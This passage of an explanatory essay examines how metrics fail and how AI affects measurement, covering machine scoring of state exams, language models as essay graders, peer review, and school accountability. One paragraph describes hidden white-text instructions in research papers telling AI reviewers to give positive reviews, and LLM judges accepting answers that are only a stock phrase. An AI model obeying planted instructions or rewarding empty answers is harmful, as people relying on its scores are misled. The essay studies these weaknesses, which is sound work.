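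Dallas asked the state to rescore about 4,600 reading tests from spring 2024, and more than 40 percent came back with higher scores. That share isn't the scoring engine's error rate, because the district presumably sent in the answers it most doubted, and a second human reader would also have changed some of a first reader's scores. But a single point can put a student over the pass mark, and a district without the staff to find doubtful scores would have kept the lower ones. In August 2024 several districts sued to stop the state from publishing school ratings, partly because of the scoring engine. A judge blocked the ratings, and the state published them a year later after winning on appeal. Texas has since decided to replace STAAR with three shorter tests a year from the 2027–28 school year.

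Massachusetts had a smaller failure in 2025, when an AI scoring system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 essays. People had been rescoring about one essay in ten, but a third-grade teacher in Lowell noticed the problem when she read her own students' essays and saw that the scores made no sense. Her district told the state, and the contractor corrected the scores. She could catch the error because she had the essays and her own judgment of their quality.

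### Language models as scorers

A language model can score an essay without any training on that question if the user gives it the essay and the scoring guide. Developers can also train it further on essays that people have scored. Either way, it responds to what the sentences mean, so it should be much harder to fool with gibberish.

It is less clear how closely AI scores match human ones. Tamara Tate and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, compared ChatGPT with trained scorers on about 1,800 essays by secondary school students. On a six-point scale, ChatGPT gave the same score as a person about 40 percent of the time, while two people agreed about 50 percent of the time. Its score was within one point of the person's in 76 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the set of essays, and it rarely gave the highest or lowest score. A teacher could use such scores on a first draft,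 but they would be a poor basis for deciding who graduates.

Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score about 13,000 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. The model gave the essays an average of 2.8 out of 6, while human scorers had given them 3.7. Adding 0.9 to every score would correct the average. But the model scored Asian American students 1.1 points lower than people did, so their corrected scores would still be about 0.2 points too low, and the researchers couldn't say why. ETS researchers had also found bias in an older scoring engine, e-rater, which favored test takers from mainland China and marked down Black Americans compared with human scorers.

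Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced. In *MisconceptDialogue*, a small OpenAI model's ratings of tutoring dialogues closely matched those of the majority of its human raters, so agreement on essays has probably improved too. The bias may not have shrunk, though, since more accurate models weren't reliably fairer in the study of call centers.

Language models also have weaknesses that the older engines lacked. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* found 17 research papers with hidden instructions, for example in white text, telling any AI reviewer to give a positive review. A student could try typing a similar instruction into a state's testing software, though it would be visible. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many language models, when asked whether answers to reasoning problems were correct, accepted answers that consisted only of a phrase such as "Let's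 solve this problem step by step". The researchers greatly reduced the problem by training a model on such tricks, much as ETS had done with BABEL. Neither study was about school exams, where students have less time to experiment, but coaching companies have plenty of time to look for tricks that work.

### Whether teaching has changed

Nobody seems to have published a study of how automated scoring changes what teachers teach. The effect would be hard to isolate in Texas, because the state introduced more written questions and machine scoring within a year of each other. Teachers who now assign more writing may be responding to the questions, and teachers were already drilling a writing formula when Hillocks visited, long before machine scoring.

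The hopeful case for machine scoring is that it makes written answers affordable and that gains on those answers carry over to other writing. The Texas figures show that it does make them affordable, but schools haven't yet tested whether the gains carry over. Researchers could find out the way Koretz and colleagues did in 1991, by giving a sample of students an unfamiliar writing task with no consequences and having experienced teachers score it.

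Cheap scoring could also make such checks routine. Koretz has proposed putting a few questions of an unfamiliar kind into every state test, so that officials can see how much of a school's gain disappears when the format changes. The main obstacle used to be the expense of writing and scoring new kinds of questions every year. A state that spent some of its savings on these questions would know how far to trust its scores, but it would also have to publish the results even when they were embarrassing.

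## Why institutions keep failing metrics, and when they drop them

Officials who learn that their state's test scores are inflated still have reasons to keep using them. Federal law requires the tests, home buyers look up the results, and the governor has probably taken credit for the gains. The last step in the argument about AI is that pressures like these delay correction until the damage is hard to undo.

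### What keeps a bad number in place

Much of the demand for a metric comes from outsiders who can't judge the work directly. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology on the oversight of AI systems, points out that regulators want clear thresholds and buyers want comparable ratings, although a single score hides trade-offs. If the pension company's managers lose faith in call scores, the large employers whose staff it advises may still ask for them every quarter, and their contracts may pay the company extra when the average exceeds 85. To drop the scores, the company would have to renegotiate every contract with nothing equally simple to offer instead.

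Competition makes a failing metric harder to drop, because people tend to take silence as bad news. Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, checked which secondary schools published their main exam result on their websites or in their reports. In Cardiff, 12 of 17 did, and the five that didn't had results significantly below the local average. In Plymouth, only 6 of 16 did, and all six were above average. A parent who assumes that a silent school has poor results will usually be right, so even a school that considers the measure misleading has a reason to publish it.

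An institution may still be ranked after it stops cooperating with a ranking. In November 2022 Yale and Harvard stopped supplying data for the *U.S. News* law school rankings, and dozens of schools followed. The magazine changed its formula to rely more on public data and kept ranking them.

The managers who could drop a metric have often built their reputations on it. If the pension company's head of advice abandons call scores, she gives up her proof that she raised them. Any benefit from better advice will appear years later, when someone else has her job. The people harmed by a metric may never connect the harm with it. The English eye patients who lost their vision would have known only that the hospital had postponed their appointments.

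### Institutions that need people less

These obstacles are older than AI, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect that AI will make them worse. People steer institutions openly by voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions have also had to consider people's interests because they needed people to work, pay taxes from their wages and serve as soldiers.

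As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at these tasks, competition pushes companies and governments to use it. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens' work and goodwill. Losses in one area spread to others, since people with less money have less influence over politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose control of their own civilization this way, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

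A weaker version of the argument requires only that institutions pursue their targets and that AI does what managers tell it to. Suppose the pension company replaces its advisers with software that talks to customers. A human adviser takes some care even when nobody pays for it, but software set up to maximize call scores will provide only the care that raises them.

Advisers also argue with managers, talk to journalists and resign. A company that can't easily replace them has to take some notice, while one that doesn't need them can keep a bad score for longer. Losing this pressure would slow correction even if AI had no effect on the cost of measurement.

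In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) objects that if AI systems do what their owners intend, the owners stay in control. Wages may disappear, but the profits from AI would still go to human shareholders. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power. Davidson therefore thinks extreme concentration of power is much more likely than everyone losing power.

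Kulveit has replied that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than directs it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. Kulveit expects AI systems to serve the institution in the same way, whatever its nominal head wants. Another reader pointed out that English kings lost much of their power through rebellion and an execution, which were neither gradual nor hard to notice.

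Who ends up in control matters less for the weaker version. If a school system is run to raise its scores, students lose out even if the minister remains in charge. Davidson's other objection, that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond with the help of better AI, applies more directly. But that argument depends on whether people can see the problem. Australia's government took about four years to stop Robodebt, although lawyers had warned against income averaging before the scheme began.

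In *Why do we need social singularity*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts like Kulveit's leave out resistance, because their feedback loops only ever strengthen the drift, as if people wouldn't organize against it. He expects major social conflict, which could begin before advanced AI arrives because people act on what they expect a technology to do. His evidence is historical analogies, which he describes as mainly heuristic, so it doesn't show when resistance would succeed. The token leaderboards ended within months, which slightly supports his view, though the companies were paying for the waste themselves.

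### Whether checking can keep up

People can resist a misleading metric more effectively if they can show that it misleads, which requires someone to check the work it measures. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models scientific conferences where reviewers score more papers than they have time to verify. A reviewer can check a paper properly, for example by rerunning its code, or judge it by signs such as polished writing and small gains on standard tests.

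The share of papers that reviewers check properly, q, is the hours they have for checking divided by the hours they would need to check everything, up to a maximum of 1. The hours needed depend on how many papers arrive and how long a decisive check takes. A ten-hour check that settles only half of the question counts as 20 hours in the model.

You and colleagues then derive two results. The first is how closely scores track the papers' true merit:

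correlation = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² · r)

Here r is the variance of reviewers' errors on unchecked papers divided by the variance of true merit. As a field matures and real improvements get smaller, r rises and the correlation falls.

In the second result, authors divide their effort between research and polish. Each unit of polish adds (1 − q)·γ to an author's expected score, where γ is what it adds if nobody checks the paper. Research has diminishing returns, so if a unit of polish adds at least as much as the first unit of research, her best choice is to spend all her effort on polish.

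In this example with invented numbers, reviewers have 8,000 hours a year, r is 1, γ starts at 1, and the first unit of research adds 0.5 to a paper's score.

| Situation | Papers | Hours per check | Share checked | Correlation of score and merit | Return on polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10 | 80% | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| AI doubles the number of papers | 2,000 | 10 | 40% | 0.86 | 0.6 |
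| AI also halves the time per check | 2,000 | 5 | 80% | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| AI only triples the value of polish | 1,000 | 10 | 80% | 0.98 | 0.6 |

In the second and fourth rows, authors gain more from polish than from research, starting with the first unit. The fourth row is more worrying because the scores still look excellent. Reviewers check four papers in five, yet authors already have no reason to do research. The correlation describes papers that have already been written, so it doesn't show that authors lack an incentive to do research.

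The formula probably overstates the correlations. It squares (1 − q), which fits a conference where every score blends checked and unchecked judgment. If reviewers check some papers fully and others not at all, as You and colleagues describe, (1 − q) should not be squared, and the correlations of 0.98 and 0.86 would fall to 0.91 and 0.79. The result about authors' effort doesn't change.

In this model, AI weakens the link between scores and merit if it makes papers easier to write or polish, and strengthens the link if it makes decisive checks easier. You and colleagues therefore oppose training AI to predict the scores human reviewers would give, because that would produce more scores without more checking. They would rather have AI rerun experiments, test whether results depend on lucky settings, and match each claim to its evidence. They also warn that checking can become a ritual. At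 a 2024 conference, an AI tool helped authors comply with a checklist, but they could satisfy it with invented justifications.

The model has no data behind it, and it reduces a paper's merit to one number. You and colleagues say the model would be wrong or incomplete if a field's scores stayed closely tied to merit for a long time despite little checking and noisy judgments. But the same arithmetic applies to a city that pays for inspection reports. If AI lets inspectors file twice as many reports, the city has to halve the cost of checking each one to stay where it was.

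### What happened when Wales dropped its league tables

From 1992, newspapers in England and Wales ranked secondary schools by the share of students who earned at least five good grades in the GCSE exams, taken at age 16. In July 2001 the Welsh government, which had recently gained control of education, stopped publishing the tables. It wanted an alternative to England's treatment of parents as consumers, and said that neither teachers nor the public supported the tables, though nobody had shown that the measure had failed.

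England kept its tables, and the two school systems had been nearly identical, so Burgess and colleagues could estimate the effect of dropping them in Wales. They matched each Welsh school with a similar English one and compared students' progress before and after 2001. According to a University of Bristol summary, results in the two countries were very similar until then and diverged sharply afterward. Welsh students lost the equivalent of 1.92 GCSE grades each, roughly a C instead of a B in two subjects. The share with five good grades fell by 3.4 percentage points per school.

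The loss was uneven. Burgess and colleagues report no effect in the top quarter of schools in the league tables. According to Tes' *Abolishing league tables impacts results*, students in the weakest quarter lost three grades, and students from deprived backgrounds fared worst. Critics had also blamed league tables for separating rich and poor students into different schools, but ending them didn't reduce the separation.

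English schools may have become better at gaming the ranked measure. Burgess and colleagues found a similar fall on a measure that the government did not publish, which is evidence against this, but both measures come from the same exams, so coaching could have raised both. On PISA, an international test with no consequences for schools, Welsh students scored below English ones in 2006 and further below in 2009. Wales had no separate PISA results before 2006, so we can't tell whether the gap opened when Wales stopped publishing its tables.

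Wales began grading its schools publicly again in 2011. The University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice* says news coverage of the university's findings contributed to the reversal, and Wales's poor PISA results probably did too. The Welsh case is good evidence that dropping an imperfect metric can hurt the people with the least influence over the decision, but it doesn't show whether Welsh schools got better at anything that exams don't measure.

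### No Child Left Behind and Microsoft's rankings

The American law that required every student to pass by 2014 was due for renewal in 2007. Congress couldn't agree on a replacement, so it kept funding the old law for eight more years. As the target rose, more schools missed it, and by 2011 nearly half did. The penalties had at first fallen mostly on schools with many poor students, but now they threatened schools in well-off suburbs, where parents had more influence. This probably helped change the politics.

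Starting in 2012, the Obama administration exempted more than 40 states from the 100 percent target. In return, they had to adopt other reforms, such as judging teachers partly by test scores, which angered teachers' unions. In spring 2015, about a fifth of eligible students in New York refused to take the state tests. That December, large majorities of both parties in Congress passed the Every Student Succeeds Act.

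The new law left most of the penalties to the states and requires them to judge schools by at least one measure besides test scores and graduation rates. Most states chose chronic absence, which schools could already count with little effort, so the requirement mostly added another easily collected measure.

It is hard to say what harm the change did. The weakest students' NAEP scores began to fall around 2013, after the exemptions but before the new law. Some researchers blame weaker accountability, but school budget cuts after the 2008 recession and the spread of smartphones also fit the timing.

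Microsoft gave up its metric with much less public debate. For years its managers had to grade employees on a curve, so the manager of a team of ten might have to rate two people as top performers and one as poor, however good they all were. Even if the company had assigned people to teams of ten at random, about 35 percent of teams would have had nobody from its weakest tenth, and their managers would still have had to rate someone as poor.

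In 2012 the journalist Kurt Eichenwald reported in *Vanity Fair* that every current and former Microsoft employee he had interviewed called the ranking the most destructive process in the company. They said it led people to compete with colleagues instead of with other companies, and to avoid joining strong teams. In July 2013 the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, reorganized the company so that its divisions would cooperate more. That November, the head of human resources told staff that the company was ending both the curve and ratings.

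Nobody has published a controlled estimate of how ranking employees affected Microsoft's work. In a laboratory experiment by Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, people were 6 to 12 percent more productive when their supervisor had to rank them, but ranking did harm when they could sabotage one another. Microsoft may have gained more than it lost, though its programmers had plenty of chances to withhold help. Its rivals did not all draw the same lesson. In the same week, the press reported that Yahoo had introduced a similar system.

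In all three cases, much of the pressure came from people the decision-makers needed. Welsh ministers needed teachers and voters, Congress needed parents and state governments, and Microsoft needed engineers who could leave for another company. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because a company that can do without most of its engineers has much less reason to listen to them. But the institutions dropped their metrics in all three cases, so these cases can't show how often similar pressure fails.

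### Which remedies have evidence

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend weaker rewards and separate jobs, which limit the harm a metric does. Other remedies help people find out that a metric has failed, or force an institution to act when it has.

Independent audit has the strongest support. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues chose a group of factories at random, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors wrongly passed far fewer factories, and the factories then polluted less. English police forces also recorded crime more fully once outside inspectors returned.

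Unpredictable measurement can work too. In a randomized trial in Rajasthan, India, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues compared fixed police checkpoints for drunk drivers with checkpoints that moved among several places. The fixed checkpoints had no clear effect, while the moving ones reduced night accidents by 17 percent and deaths by 25 percent. An employer could similarly use AI to score calls on different questions each month. Keeping the standards secret would be unfair to an employee who wants to dispute a dismissal, so the employer could publish all the questions and hide only which ones count that month, as exam boards effectively do.

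The evidence for using several measures at once is weaker. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology recommends measures that constrain one another, so that if improving one worsens another, the decline is visible. England's star ratings had about 50 measures, but managers focused mainly on the few that could get them fired. Since 2004 the United Kingdom has paid family doctors according to their scores on a set of indicators, which at first numbered well over 100. Doran and colleagues found that the care the scheme paid for improved at first, while care outside it eventually fell slightly below its earlier trend.

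The essay also proposes that every major evaluation scheme expire unless someone shows that it still works. An expiry date does little unless the metric stops by default. No Child Left Behind, for example, stayed in force after Congress missed the law's renewal date.

Dropping a metric can also do harm, as the doctors' scheme shows. In 2014 England stopped paying for 12 of the indicators, and Minchin and colleagues found that recorded performance fell on all of them within a year. The share of patients with high blood pressure whose records showed lifestyle advice fell by 62 percentage points, while thyroid tests for patients who needed them fell by 12 points. Much of the advice may never have been given, or doctors may have gone on giving it without recording it. Changes in record-keeping are a less likely explanation for the drop in thyroid tests, because laboratories record them automatically,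 so some useful care probably ended with the payments.

A right to complain helps most when it can stop the metric itself. Robodebt's appeals tribunal could cancel one person's debt but couldn't stop the method that had produced it. Teachers in Houston got further by suing their school district, which used value-added scores from a private company's software in deciding whom to dismiss. The company kept its formula secret, and in 2017 a federal judge let the lawsuit proceed because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

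The Houston teachers had legally protected jobs and a union that could pay for a lawsuit. Most people harmed by a bad metric have neither, so a complaint route would need someone to bring cases on their behalf. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* suggests that overseers should regularly ask who is being harmed and who has standing to raise the question. I know of no institution that has tested giving such overseers the power to suspend a metric.
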